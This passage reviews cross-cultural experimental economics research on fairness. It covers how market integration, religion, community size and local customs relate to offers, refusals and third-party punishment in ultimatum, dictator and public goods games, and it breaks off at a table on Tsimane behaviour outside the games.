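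Fear of refusal does not seem to explain why groups that trade more make higher offers. When Henrich and colleagues added each group's income-maximising offer to the analysis, the coefficients for markets and cooperation stayed large. But the researchers had only nine rough estimates of that offer.

Even a perfect ranking could not show what causes what. Trade may teach people to be fair, or people who already deal fairly with outsiders may find it easier to trade with them. Something else, such as a road, a school or a government that enforces agreements, may also produce both. Henrich and colleagues write that they have "no way of knowing" which came first. They say that finding out would require an outside event that changed how people live without directly changing how generous they are, and that there was no such event in the histories of the societies they studied.

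The correlation still counts against the popular idea that people outside the market divide money more equally. The economist Jean-Philippe Platteau had argued that norms of equal sharing in small-scale societies hold back development, because anyone who produces more has to give the extra away. Henrich and Ensminger replied in their proposal that the most equal offers in the first round came from the more market-oriented societies, and the least equal from the less market-oriented ones. The games can't show whether sharing norms discourage work.

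### One script and a better measure

In *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume* (2014), Ensminger and Henrich call the loose guidelines of the first round a mistake, though probably a necessary one, since nobody knew whether the games would work in remote places. They also realized that a subjective ranking of markets was not enough, and that they had no consistent data on income, wealth or education to test other explanations. In 2002 the team met at the California Institute of Technology to write a common protocol, and they did most of the fieldwork in 2003 and 2004.

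Fieldworkers now set the stake at a day's local wage and paid everyone a fifth of that for turning up. They explained the games to each player alone and tested whether they understood. A second translator translated each script back into the original language to catch errors. In all, 2,148 people in fifteen populations took part. Four of the small-scale societies (the Hadza, Tsimane, Orma and Au) had taken part before, and most of the rest were new.

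The new measure of market integration was the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, herded, hunted or fished, averaged over the households in each community. The Hadza bought none of their food, the Au 1 percent and the Tsimane 7 percent. The Shuar of Ecuador bought 22 percent and the Orma 72 percent, while workers in Accra and townspeople in Missouri bought all of theirs.

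Joseph Henrich and thirteen co-authors reported the results in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). They also asked whether each player belonged to a world religion, which they defined as Christianity or Islam. They reasoned that trade among strangers needs shared expectations of fairness, and that religions with moral rules and a threat of divine punishment may help to spread them. The table shows each effect after controlling for the other and for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size.

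| Game | Rise in offer for each extra 20 points of food bought | Rise in offer for members of a world religion |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 3.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Ultimatum game | 2.0 points | 10.4 points |
| Third-party punishment game | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |
| All three together | 2.4 points | 6.0 points |

The model predicts that dictators in a community that buys all its food and follows a world religion will give about 23 points more than dictators in one that buys no food and follows a local religion. The market accounts for 17 of those points and religion for 6. This predicted gap is as wide as the whole range of the actual averages. In the ultimatum game, the predicted gap is about 20 points.

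All these variables together explained only 10 to 14 percent of the variation in individual offers in each game. The share of food bought explained 52 percent of the variation in average dictator gifts between populations, but this figure is higher because averaging removes most of the differences between people.

### What survived the controls

The link between market integration and higher offers remained when the researchers allowed for differences between continents and for the likelihood that people at the same site resemble one another, and whether they measured market integration by household, community or whole population. It also remained when they accounted for how readily responders in each population refused, so people in market societies were not offering more simply because their neighbours were quicker to refuse. The dictator results also support this.

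The religion result is much weaker. It fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the dictator game, and there was no effect in the third-party punishment game. In ten of the fifteen populations, at least 97 percent of players were Christian or Muslim, so those populations provide almost no evidence about the effect of belonging to a world religion. The estimate depends on the Hadza, none of whom belonged to one, and on four mixed populations in Siberia, Kenya, Ecuador and Colombia. When the researchers allowed for differences between continents, the effect of religion on offers disappeared. Henrich and his co-authors call any conclusion about religion tentative, which seems right.

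Community size had no consistent link with offers, though it did predict how readily people refused them.

The 2010 analysis does not include the score for payoffs to cooperation, although in the first round that score had a slightly stronger link with offers than the market index did. The second round therefore confirmed the earlier finding about markets but did not test the one about payoffs to cooperation.

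In the first round, the Au of New Guinea had made fairly high offers although they hardly traded, so the researchers deliberately made their test harder by adding a second New Guinea society, the Sursurunga. The Sursurunga buy a quarter of their food, and they too gave more than the pattern predicted. Without the Sursurunga, market integration explains 58 percent of the variation in average dictator gifts, and without the Au it explains 71 percent. These higher figures show that the idea works well elsewhere, but the two New Guinea societies are real exceptions. Something other than market trade must also lead to large offers, and the obvious candidate is the region's elaborate custom of gift-giving.

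Carolyn Lesorogol and Jean Ensminger ran dictator games in which not even the experimenter could learn who gave what, to test whether people gave in order to impress the fieldworker. The players were Orma, Samburu and people in rural Missouri. According to Ensminger and Henrich, the Orma and Samburu were just as generous as before, while the Missourians gave less. So in at least these two Kenyan herding societies, people were not giving to impress the fieldworker.

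It is less clear whether higher offers reflect greater kindness. Henrich and his co-authors chose money and anonymity partly because both are typical of markets, and thought they would prompt people to use whatever rules they had for dealings outside lasting relationships. If so, a person from Accra may offer more than a Hadza because she knows a rule for splitting cash, without being kinder in general. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* questions more broadly whether a standard procedure makes results from different cultures comparable at all, using the Machiguenga as its example. Even when experimenters use the same script, players may understand it as describing different situations.

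The theory is about trade with strangers, but the share of food bought measures only how much people depend on the market, not whom they trade with. A herder who buys all his maize from one shopkeeper he has known for twenty years scores the same as one who buys all of his from strangers.

### Do traders within a society offer more?

In the first round of studies, the traders in a village generally did not offer more than their neighbours, though one might expect them to if buying and selling made people fairer. Henrich and colleagues found no significant relation between having worked for wages and offers in the Tsimane, Aché, Gnau, Au, Machiguenga or Mapuche samples. Wage workers clearly offered more only among the Orma. The uncertain link between cash crops and higher offers among the Machiguenga did not appear among the Au or the Gnau. Among the Au, people who grew more food for their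 own use offered more.

In Henrich and Ensminger's theory of cultural learning, people pick up fairness as a norm from those around them. If so, everyone in a trading society learns it, including those who seldom trade, and offers would vary with market trade between societies but not within them. The argument is coherent, but it means the theory can be tested only by comparing societies, which are far fewer than the hundreds of individual players.

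In the second round, offers did rise with the share of food that a player's household bought. But the researchers didn't limit the comparison to people in the same community, because they saw norms as belonging to communities. The household result therefore mixes differences between neighbours with differences between villages thousands of kilometres apart, so it doesn't contradict the earlier failure to find a link among neighbours.

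### Five Tsimane villages

The Tsimane of Bolivia allow a more direct test because their villages lie along a river at very different distances from the market town of San Borja. Gurven (2004), in *Economic Games Among the Amazonian Tsimane*, compared five villages of 40 to 70 people. Two were within half a day's walk of the town or a few hours by bus. The others were several days upstream by dugout canoe, the farthest about six. Players near the town visited it seven times as often as those upstream, had five times as much schooling and did eight times as much wage work outside the village.

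| Village | Distance from town | Proposers | Average ultimatum offer | Average contribution to public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Mendez | near | 17 | 42% | 63% |
| La Pampita | near | 16 | 29% | 51% |
| Cachuela | far | 11 | 41% | 27% |
| Catumare | far | 10 | 37% | 60% |
| Ocuña | far | 16 | 39% | 61% |

The highest and the lowest offers both came from villages near the town. Overall, the nearby villages offered 36 percent and the distant ones 39, the opposite of what we would expect if people offered more where they trade in markets. A person's village was the best predictor in both games, accounting for 13 percent of the variation in ultimatum offers and 26 percent in the public goods game.

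A village could also be generous in one game and not in the other. People in Cachuela made some of the largest ultimatum offers but put by far the least into the common pot. So people don't learn one general level of generosity from their neighbours.

This is good evidence that offers depend on the village, but weaker evidence that markets have no effect. With only 70 offers, the result is compatible with villages near the market offering anything from about ten points less to three or four points more than distant ones, and the true uncertainty is larger because there are only five villages. There could still be a modest market effect within that range. Gurven suggests other reasons why comparing villages by distance might not reveal one. Families move from downstream to upstream villages and take their habits with them, and the people most involved in the market may have been away working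 when he ran the games.

Tsimane with more individual contact with the market did not consistently make larger offers. Those who read and spoke Spanish better offered more, and so did frequent visitors to the town once Gurven controlled for differences between villages. But people with more schooling offered less when he considered all the market variables together. The Spanish effect was no longer statistically significant once he also controlled for how many dependants a household had to feed. Gurven adds that people who learn Spanish and go to town are a self-selected group, so even a reliable correlation with offers would not show that town life had changed them.

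### Sixteen Pahari Korwa villages

Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace made the same point with more villages in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations* (2011), which describes public goods games in 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. The villages differed from one another about as much as whole societies had in the cross-cultural project. Lamba and Mace concluded that when researchers sample one or two villages per society, the differences they call cultural may reflect local conditions, such as village size and nearby resources.

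They followed this with ultimatum games in 21 Korwa villages, published in 2013 as *The Evolution of Fairness*. The villages did not play alike, and proposers did not offer more where responders demanded more. Neither result is what we would expect if the Korwa shared a norm of fairness.

Henrich, Richerson and colleagues (2012), who led the cross-cultural project, had already replied to the first study, arguing that the Korwa results extend their work rather than contradict it. They had reported large differences between villages of the same people, such as the Tsimane, and had found that behaviour depends on the game. In their view, the Korwa villages also differ in ways that individual differences can't explain, as one would expect if communities have their own norms.

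Much of this dispute is about whether norms are the same throughout an ethnic group, as Lamba and Mace expect, or can differ from village to village, as Henrich's side allows. The second view fits the data more easily, but it is harder to refute, since almost any stable difference between villages could count as a norm. Studying people who move would provide a better test. If a family takes up the habits of its new village while its income and land stay the same, norms are probably the reason. In the honey experiments with the Hadza, players' contributions similarly followed those of the camp they were living in.

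Whoever is right about norms, the Korwa and Tsimane results weaken the comparison between societies. A team that visited La Pampita instead of Puerto Mendez would get an estimate for the Tsimane thirteen points lower. That gap is larger than the one the second round's model predicts between people who buy all their food and people who buy none. In the second round, researchers sampled several communities in many places, but in some places they ran the ultimatum game in only one community.

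### How far do institutions reach?

Brian Paciotti and Craig Hadley offered a different explanation in *The Ultimatum Game in Southwestern Tanzania* (2003). They compared two peoples in the same region, the Sukuma and the Pimbwe. The Sukuma have an organisation called Sungusungu, which catches thieves and settles disputes across many villages, while Pimbwe institutions are more local. The Sukuma made more generous offers, which Paciotti and Hadley attributed to the wider reach of Sukuma institutions. In their view, people who can rely on rules being enforced far from home get used to treating distant people fairly.

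This explanation competes with the market one but also overlaps with it. Traders need some way to deal with cheats, and institutions that reach across villages make trade safer. In the first round's rankings, markets and social complexity were almost impossible to tell apart, so the apparent effect of markets may partly be due to courts, chiefs or councils. Comparing the Sukuma and Pimbwe can't settle the question either, because they differ in many other ways.

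### Greenland and a collection of folktales

Researchers have since moved from the ultimatum game to studying whom people treat well. In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco (2023) studied 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where people who live from the market and people who do not are often neighbours. Participants had a chance to break a rule for their own gain. Those involved in the market behaved better towards anonymous people than others did. They also treated fellow villagers and outsiders alike, while those outside the market treated fellow villagers better than outsiders.

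Because Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco compared people within the same village, differences between villages can't explain the result. It also held when they controlled for childhood background, kinship, religion and contact with the wider world. It is the clearest exception to earlier studies that found no market effect among neighbours. But the study didn't assign people to the market, and those who choose wage work may have been more even-handed to begin with.

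The Greenland result suggests that the ultimatum game was not an ideal test of the market idea. In the second round, both players came from the same community, although they didn't know each other's names. If trade mainly teaches people to treat outsiders as they treat neighbours, a game between neighbours could miss much of its effect. A low offer in Camisea would then also be weak evidence of how a Machiguenga would treat a stranger from downriver, who might be offered even less.

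In *Market Exposure and Human Morality* (2023), the economist Benjamin Enke analysed the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. Where people had used money and traded with other communities, their stories put more emphasis on helping others, trust, moral rules that apply to everybody, and guilt, shame and anger.

Enke also tried to isolate the effect of trade by comparing neighbouring societies. He used two features of geography that morals could not have caused: closeness to old trade routes, and a varied local environment, which gives neighbours different goods to exchange. Both suggested that markets shape morality, though he regards the evidence as tentative. Trade routes also brought priests, soldiers and tax collectors, any of whom could have changed the stories. A people may also tell stories about fairness either because they are fair or because they have trouble with cheats.

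### Which designs could show cause?

Even a careful comparison of fifteen societies can show only that markets and high offers are correlated. Comparing neighbours in one village, as in Greenland, rules out differences between villages, but fairer people may still be more likely to go into trade. Geography can help show whether trade makes people fairer, but only if it affects fairness solely through trade. That is hard to defend for a trade route and only slightly easier for a river journey to San Borja.

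Researchers could learn more by playing the games before and after a road or a market reaches some villages but not others. If offers rise in the newly connected villages and stay the same in the rest, the road is a plausible cause, provided offers in the two groups were following similar trends beforehand. Ideally a government or charity would choose by lottery which villages to connect first, which would rule out reverse causation and unmeasured differences between the villages. A road would still bring schools and officials along with trade.

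Such an experiment would have to be large. The second round's model predicts that ultimatum offers would rise by about five points if a road led people to buy half their food where they had previously bought none. Individual Tsimane offers typically differ from the average by about 14 points, and people in the same village play somewhat alike. A study would therefore need about seventeen villages with the road and seventeen without, with twenty proposers in each village, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That is nearly 700 proposers from one people, more than in the whole first round.

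## Who refuses an offer, and who punishes on behalf of others?

Trade partly explains who offers more, but refusals follow a different pattern. Tsimane responders accepted every offer, while the Au and the Gnau, who live near each other in the forests of Papua New Guinea, refused about a third of the offers they received. Some of those refusals are the strangest in the first round, because the responders turned down more than half the money.

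### Too generous to accept

David Tracer, an anthropologist who had worked in the area for years, ran the games among the Au. Few of the eight Au refusals were responses to stingy offers, since only one proposer offered 20 percent or less.

Henrich and colleagues connect this with competitive gift-giving in much of New Guinea. Someone who accepts a gift, even one he never asked for, has to repay it when the giver chooses. If the gift is large, he also ranks below the giver until he repays it. A man who gives a great deal is therefore trying to raise his rank, and the recipient can refuse the gift to avoid becoming his inferior. An Au responder offered seven coins out of ten by a stranger may be thinking about what he will owe later.

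Henrich and colleagues suggested that people refuse large offers to avoid owing a debt. But the game is anonymous, so no giver could ever collect. The explanation works only if players carried a habit from daily life into the game, or doubted that their partner would stay unknown. Either is possible in a small village. Because the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, it needs a separate test. An experimenter could let a lottery choose the split in half the games. If people refuse large offers to avoid debt, they should accept them when the lottery chooses, since they would owe nobody. If they dislike ending up with far more than their partner, they should refuse the lottery's large offers too.

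### Ghana, Colombia and Russia

People far from New Guinea also refused generous offers. In the second round, people in six of the fourteen non-student populations became more likely to refuse as offers rose from half the stake to all of it. In two populations, at least half of the responders would have turned down the entire stake. The researchers doubt that these people were confused, since everyone had to answer at least two test questions in a row correctly before playing.

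Donna Bahry and Rick Wilson also found people refusing generous offers in Russia. Proposers there nearly always split a day's wage evenly, and about half the responders said they would refuse an offer of the whole sum. Of the 24 people whose partners offered more than half, eight refused.

These cases weaken the debt explanation, at least as a general one. Barr and colleagues report that the highest offer responders would accept averaged 88 percent of the stake in Accra and in the fishing villages of Sanquianga, on Colombia's Pacific coast, and 93 percent among the Au. Neither Accra nor Sanquianga is known for competitive gift-giving.

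A dislike of inequality explains the pattern fairly well. In the model that Barr and colleagues use, a responder who receives the whole stake gains 1 but loses a quarter of *a*, the measure of how much he dislikes inequality, so he refuses if *a* is greater than 4. A dictator with an *a* of 4 gives 37.5 percent, so refusals of very large offers should appear mainly in populations where dictators are generous, as they did. Among the Hadza, Tsimane, Gusii and Maragoli, whose average dictator gifts were 35 percent or less, the average maximum acceptable offer was the full stake. It was lowest in populations that gave more than 40 percent.

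The model cannot explain why people refuse an equal split, because refusal leaves the two players as equal as before and both poorer. People did this in only two populations. Among the Hadza, 16 percent of responders, or five people, would have refused half. Among the Sursurunga, who live on an island off New Guinea, 28 percent would have. A third of Sursurunga proposers also offered more than half, a larger share than anywhere else. One might expect this where a gift of any size is a challenge. So a dislike of lopsided splits probably explains the results in Accra and Sanquianga, while something like the debt explanation is still useful for New Guinea.

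### Eleven answers from each responder

Low offers were rare in the first round of experiments, but in the second, responders said in advance whether they would accept each possible offer. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports the results from 1,762 adults in fifteen populations.

In every population, refusals became rarer as offers rose from nothing to half the stake, but the refusal rate varied widely between populations. Fewer than 15 percent of people would refuse a tenth of the stake among the Tsimane, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Samburu of Kenya, the Yasawa islanders of Fiji and the villagers of Isanga in Tanzania. In four other populations, more than 60 percent would.

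Henrich and colleagues also report that 56.5 percent of all players refused a tenth of the stake, which does not fit these figures. Even if everyone refused in the four strictest populations, 60 percent in the next six and 15 percent in the remaining five, the average would be just under 56 percent, and the true figure is probably much lower.

Because of these differences, the income-maximising offer was a tenth of the stake in eight populations and half the stake in two others.

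The minimum offer a responder would accept depended more on the responder's population than on individual characteristics. Differences between populations accounted for 34 percent of the variation in minimum acceptable offers. Sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth explained only 16 percent on their own, and adding them to population raised the total to 41.5 percent. In the data of Barr and colleagues, a player's society explains only 10 percent of the variation in dictator gifts, but 33 percent of the variation in how small a gift has to be before a third player pays to punish it.

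### Paying to punish for someone else

In the third-party punishment game, two-thirds of third players would give up one of their five coins to take three from a dictator who gave nothing. The share ranged from about 28 percent among the Tsimane and the Hadza to more than 90 percent among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. Some of the Hadza who punished had mistaken the fine for a bet.

In *More 'altruistic' punishment in larger societies*, Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2008) looked for a reason. They ranked twelve of the societies by the number of people who live together in a typical camp, village or town. The table lists these sizes beside the averages from Barr and colleagues, which are percentages of the stake.

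| Society | Local group | Dictator gift | Smallest ultimatum offer accepted | Smallest gift not fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 33 | 26 | 25 | 9 |
| Shuar | 100 | 35 | 7 | 23 |
| Yasawa | 104 | 35 | 6 | 7 |
| Sursurunga | 215 | 41 | 37 | 10 |
| Tsimane | 230 | 26 | 7 | 4 |
| Au | 242 | 41 | 20 | 31 |
| Isanga | 1,500 | 36 | 7 | 31 |
| Sanquianga | 1,900 | 47 | 12 | 25 |
| Samburu | 2,000 | 40 | 6 | 22 |
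| Maragoli | 3,067 | 35 | 30 | 40 |
| Gusii | 3,580 | 33 | 38 | 41 |
| Accra | 2,000,000 | 42 | 13 | 26 |

Third parties in the six smaller societies fined gifts below about 14 percent on average, compared with about 31 percent in the six larger ones. The correlation between a society's size rank and this threshold is roughly 0.7. The correlation between size rank and the threshold for refusing an offer is below 0.2, and the average refusal thresholds are almost the same, at 17 percent in the smaller societies and 18 percent in the larger ones. People in small societies refuse low offers made to them about as readily as anyone else, but they seldom pay to punish a stranger for being stingy to somebody else.

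The contrast is less clear than these averages suggest. The Sursurunga raise the average refusal rate for small societies, partly because some of them refused even an equal split. However, in their 2010 analysis of markets and religion, Henrich and his colleagues found that people in larger communities refused more readily. A comparison of twelve societies could easily miss a modest link between size and refusal.

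The larger societies in the table also differ in livelihood, living by farming, herding, commercial fishing or wage work, while the smaller ones forage or garden. Marlowe and colleagues controlled for region, which did not weaken the result, but not for markets or schooling. They suggest that in a camp of thirty, everyone knows who cheats and can avoid him. In a town, people deal with strangers whose reputations they don't know, so cooperation may depend on bystanders who are willing to punish, including those paid to do it, such as police and judges.

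The Au and the Shuar punished on behalf of others far more than the size of their societies would predict. Marlowe and colleagues point out that both had fought frequent wars until about thirty years earlier, and that a group at war must be able to discipline men who stay at home. This is a reasonable explanation, but they offered it after the fact to account for two exceptions.

### Why call a refusal spiteful?

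In *The 'spiteful' origins of human cooperation* (2011), Marlowe and five colleagues found that people in small societies are more willing to punish someone who has treated them badly than someone who has treated a third person badly. They found the reverse in large societies (abstract reprinted on a blog by Bownds, 2014).

The difference in cost may partly explain that reversal. A responder who refuses three coins out of ten gives up three coins and costs the proposer seven. A third player always pays one coin to take three from the giver. Fining therefore costs less than refusing any offer above one coin, so a person equally angry in both games might fine someone for a gift of a size he would accept as a responder. But these costs are the same in every society, so they can't explain why people in larger societies fine more.

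Biologists call an act spiteful if it harms another without benefiting the actor. A refusal fits this definition when two strangers play the game once, since the responder loses money, the proposer loses more, and the two won't play together again. Marlowe and colleagues call third-party punishment altruistic because the punisher pays on someone else's behalf. That label overstates the benefit to the victim, who gets none of the fine.

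The word "spite" makes refusal sound worse than Marlowe intends. He thinks that people refuse out of anger, and that anger benefits them outside the game. If your neighbours know that you lose your temper over a bad share, they will offer you a better one. A population of such people could end up sharing fairly without anyone caring about fairness. A mathematical model of spite by Patrick Forber and Rory Smead, which Bownds reports in the same post, supports part of this. When players meet people unlike themselves more often than chance would produce, both fair offers and spite are more likely to evolve.

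### Strong reciprocity

The main rival to this view is strong reciprocity, developed by Ernst Fehr, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd and others. They argue that ordinary reciprocity, or tit-for-tat, sustains cooperation between two people if they will meet again, if each knows what the other did, and if the group is small. It works badly among many people who meet once, but cooperation can survive there too if some people will punish cheats even when they lose by doing so.

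Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, illustrates this with a game in which two players may each cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets 0. A self-interested player cheats. If the victim can then pay 1 to take 3 from the cheat, doing so leaves the cheat with 0 and the victim with minus 1. Punishing makes the victim worse off, but a player who expects to be punished for cheating earns more by cooperating.

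Punishment creates a new problem, because everyone gains when somebody else does the punishing. According to the theory, emotions or learned norms make people punish without calculating whether they will benefit. Such people could survive natural selection if groups that contained them did better than groups that did not. The theory therefore works only if punishers are common and cooperate themselves.

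The second round gives it some support. Some people in every population refused low offers, and Henrich and colleagues found that populations whose third players punished more also gave more in the dictator game. The fitted line implies that a population whose threshold for fining is ten points higher gives about 1.7 points more, or 3.1 points more after adjusting for sample size and continent.

The link between fining and giving is fragile. With the twelve pairs of averages in the table, the slope is again 0.17, but fines account for only about a tenth of the variation in gifts. Without the Hadza and the Tsimane, whose gifts and fines were both small, the slope becomes slightly negative. The Gusii and the Maragoli fined the most but gave less than the average population.

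Fines did not obviously make dictators more generous either. Barr and colleagues report an average gift of 37 percent in the plain dictator game and 32 percent when a third player could punish. One explanation, from their model, is that a third player who holds half the stake makes the same division less unequal overall. Even so, the lower average is awkward for the claim that punishment by bystanders sustains cooperation.

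The fines are also rare among the Hadza, which Marlowe took as evidence against the theory. Henrich and colleagues reply that groups learn different norms and develop different habits of punishment, and that humans evolved a genetic readiness to learn and enforce the local norm. This allows for a society with almost no third-party punishment, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since almost any amount of punishment is compatible with it.

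### How much do people punish outside the game?

Guala accepts that people pay to punish in experiments but disputes that this is how real groups keep order. He accepts what he calls the narrow reading, that punishment games measure people's motives. The wide reading, that the same mechanism sustains cooperation in daily life, needs evidence from daily life, and he finds almost none.

Guala's best numbers come from Polly Wiessner's work among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari. She recorded 171 occasions on which people punished one another, mostly with words. Punishers suffered bad consequences, including broken friendships, in 8 percent of cases, and physical fights broke out in 2 percent. None of the cases that went badly for the punisher concerned sharing or free riding. Wiessner cautiously read the data as favourable to strong reciprocity. Guala's reading seems to fit the numbers better,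 since punishers lost almost no goods.

He also retells an episode from Colin Turnbull's account of the Mbuti, who hunt with nets in the Congo forest. A man called Cephu secretly set his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal. The others mocked him, and one of the leading men told him he was free to go if he thought himself too important for them. Cephu could not hunt without the group, so he apologised, and his neighbours emptied his huts of meat, including what was in his wife's cooking pot. Later that evening somebody took him some food. The punishers lost nothing by punishing him, because they acted together and ate the meat.

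In most experiments, a cheat who is punished cannot retaliate. Guala reports that when experimenters allow it, people retaliate for about a quarter of the punishments and the gains in cooperation vanish. He suspects that people punish so readily in the laboratory because they have no other way to complain and the rules protect them from retaliation.

Costly punishment may be rare because the threat of it deters people. If everyone in a group expects a beating for stealing meat, years may pass without one. This explanation needs some evidence that people do expect punishment, and foragers such as the Hadza describe moving away rather than punishing.

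More recent evidence suggests that bystanders punish wrongdoers in most small societies. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues coded thousands of passages from ethnographies of 60 mostly non-industrial societies. They found third-party punishment in about 94 percent of the societies and punishment by the victim in about 67 percent. In societies with more specialised work and more political organisation, third-party punishment on behalf of the wider community was more common and punishment by victims was less common, which fits Marlowe's pattern.

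This does not refute Guala, because Garfield and colleagues count anything that harms the offender as punishment, including gossip and ridicule, whether or not the punisher gives anything up. The high figure for third parties may also reflect what ethnographers write down, since they are more likely to record a village trial than a private quarrel. But the study found that people punish on behalf of relatives more often where kinship organises more of life. The anonymous game leaves this out, because the third player does not know whether the victim is a relative. People who will not fine a stranger for being stingy may still be very willing to defend their family.

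### Instincts for a world without strangers

In The Psychologist, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objects to the anonymous setting, arguing that people in ancestral groups all knew one another, so natural selection could not have shaped a taste for punishing anonymously. On this view, players behave as though they might meet the offender again, whatever the experimenter has told them.

Krasnow, Tooby and two co-authors (2016) tested a version of this idea, proposing that people punish someone who mistreats others because they expect him to mistreat them next. Players who didn't know how a dictator would treat them assumed that one who was mean to others would be mean to them too, and these guesses predicted how much they punished. Once players learned how the dictator would treat them, they based their punishment on that instead. People who punish on behalf of others could therefore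 be protecting themselves.

Guala thinks part of the defence against this argument is strong. People play differently in single and repeated games, so they seem to understand the difference, and in one experiment punishment grew more common over fifty rounds instead of fading. But people can still get angry in a game they know will happen only once.

### Are the people who refuse the people who cooperate?

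According to the theory of strong reciprocity, the same disposition leads people to punish cheats and to reward cooperators. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested this in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012). Their subjects played the ultimatum game and several others, including a dictator game, a trust game and a game much like Guala's. People who refused unfair offers were no more likely than others to give, to cooperate or to repay someone who had trusted them. From what the subjects told them afterwards, Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that people refuse unfair offers because they do not want to accept an inferior position.

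Henrich and colleagues believe something similar about the Au, except that the Au avoid being placed below someone by a gift that is too large. Results from a variant called the impunity game also fit this explanation. In that game, a responder who refuses loses his share but the proposer keeps his, so refusing punishes nobody and makes the outcome less equal. Even so, 30 to 40 percent of responders refuse unfair offers.

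Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, found in two large experiments that some people who refused low offers shared fairly when they were dictators, while others were simply spiteful. Strong reciprocity could exist in such a mixture even though there would be little or no overall correlation between refusing offers and sharing fairly. The mixture also means that a refusal on its own is poor evidence of fairness.

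In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that people with a record of extraordinary altruism refused unfair offers no more often than a comparison group, though they might be expected to be the most likely to punish for the common good. People who described themselves as altruistic did refuse more often, but the extraordinary altruists did not describe themselves as more altruistic than the comparison group did.

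All three of these studies come from industrialised countries, and it is hard to extend them to the Gusii or the Tsimane with data from the second round, because dictators in that round became proposers in the ultimatum game and recipients became responders. Nobody knows, therefore, what the Gusii who refused 30 percent would have given as dictators.

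## Do the games reflect how people share in daily life?

In several places, offers in the games resembled the way the fieldworkers who ran them had seen the players share food and work. Henrich and colleagues suggested that players bring habits from daily life into the experiment. But researchers who compare people's choices in the games with their behavior in daily life have mostly found little connection.

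### Whales, meat and a village collection

In Lamalera, the Indonesian whaling community, 12 of the 19 proposers offered exactly half the stake, and most of the others offered more. When a crew lands a whale, one person cuts it into parts that custom has already assigned to the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others, including some villagers who had nothing to do with the hunt. The stake was worth ten days' wages, so Henrich and colleagues think dividing it may have felt like dividing a whale.

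An Aché hunter in Paraguay gives up his own share of the animal he kills, and the other households divide the meat equally. He often leaves the carcass outside the camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful. Aché proposers were also generous in the ultimatum game, where about one in six offered more than half the stake and responders accepted every offer.

Orma players in Kenya noticed that the public goods game resembled the *harambee*, a collection to which households contribute when their community wants a road or a school. They called the game "the harambee game" and put in 58 percent of their stake on average. A quarter of the 24 players put in everything.

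Some low offers also match how people share in daily life. The Machiguenga and the Tsimane share little outside the family, and the Hadza hide food when they can.

### Generous people or a familiar rule?

These resemblances have two possible explanations. Daily life may shape how generous people are in general, in which case a Lamalera whaler would give more than a Quichua gardener in almost any game. Or players may match an unfamiliar game to a familiar situation it resembles and follow the rule for that situation. The same person could then be generous in one game and stingy in another.

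The Orma results favour the second explanation. Richer households are expected by custom to give more to a harambee, and richer players did put more into the common pot. Players one standard deviation wealthier contributed well over half a standard deviation more, after controls for age, education, income and whether a man was settled or nomadic. But wealth did not predict offers in the ultimatum game, which the Orma did not connect with harambee. If wealth made people more generous in general, richer players should have made higher ultimatum offers too.

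This evidence comes from only 24 men. Henrich and colleagues looked for an effect of wealth in twelve sets of data and found it only here. Even if wealth never mattered, twelve tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one false positive about 46 percent of the time. The result is more believable than that figure suggests, because it appeared in the game that the players had named after the harambee, and in the direction we would expect from the custom.

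There is also some evidence that some groups are more generous in general. Across six groups that played both the ultimatum game and a public goods game, average offers and average contributions had a correlation of 0.79. Six groups are very few, though, and the Tsimane village of Cachuela was generous in one game and stingy in the other.

Henrich and colleagues suspect that both explanations are partly right. People in societies with high payoffs to cooperation may offer more because the game reminds them of a particular custom, while people in market societies may have learnt a general rule for dealing fairly with strangers over money. Individual offers varied more in the societies that traded least, which fits this idea, since players there may have had no shared view of the situation. But Henrich and colleagues admit that their data can't test the idea, and most players they interviewed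 did not connect the games with anything in their own lives.

### Explanations that come after the result

People have so many customs that a researcher who already knows the result can usually find one to match it. If the Lamalera whalers had offered a fifth of the stake, a researcher could have explained the low offer by noting that custom fixes every share of a whale, so nobody there is used to deciding how much to give.

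The Aché and the Hadza both share meat widely, but they played the ultimatum game very differently. Henrich and colleagues attribute the difference to how each group shares, since the Aché give meat away without fuss while the Hadza complain and look for ways to avoid sharing. This is plausible, but if the two groups had played alike, the fact that both share meat would have seemed to explain that too. The instructions given to the Aché also compared the game to sharing meat, which may have produced the resemblance between their play and their daily sharing.

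Gurven and Winking, in *Collective Action in Action* (2008), give a cautionary example from Cachuela, a Tsimane village. In 1999 its people contributed less in the public goods game than those of any other Tsimane village. This was surprising because they visited, shared and worked together more than people in other villages did. Two years later the village split up after a violent fight, and the low contributions began to look like a sign of distrust, though an anthropologist who had left before the fight would have needed a different explanation.

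### A well, a feast and home-made beer

A stronger test is to record what individual players do outside the games. Gurven and Winking did this in Cosincho, a Tsimane village of about 215 people. In 2002, 38 proposers there played the dictator game for roughly a day's wage, and 36 played the ultimatum game. Over a year, researchers visited families for three hours at a time and noted every half hour who was eating, drinking or visiting whom. They also recorded who helped dig an eight-metre well, which took nine working days. All 41 eligible men were asked to help, but only 19 did.

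| What people did | Players compared | Dictator gifts | Ultimatum offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days spent digging the well | 18 | no link | no link |
| Share of their food that went outside the immediate family | 14 | no link | larger |
| Time spent visiting | about 35 | no link | no link |
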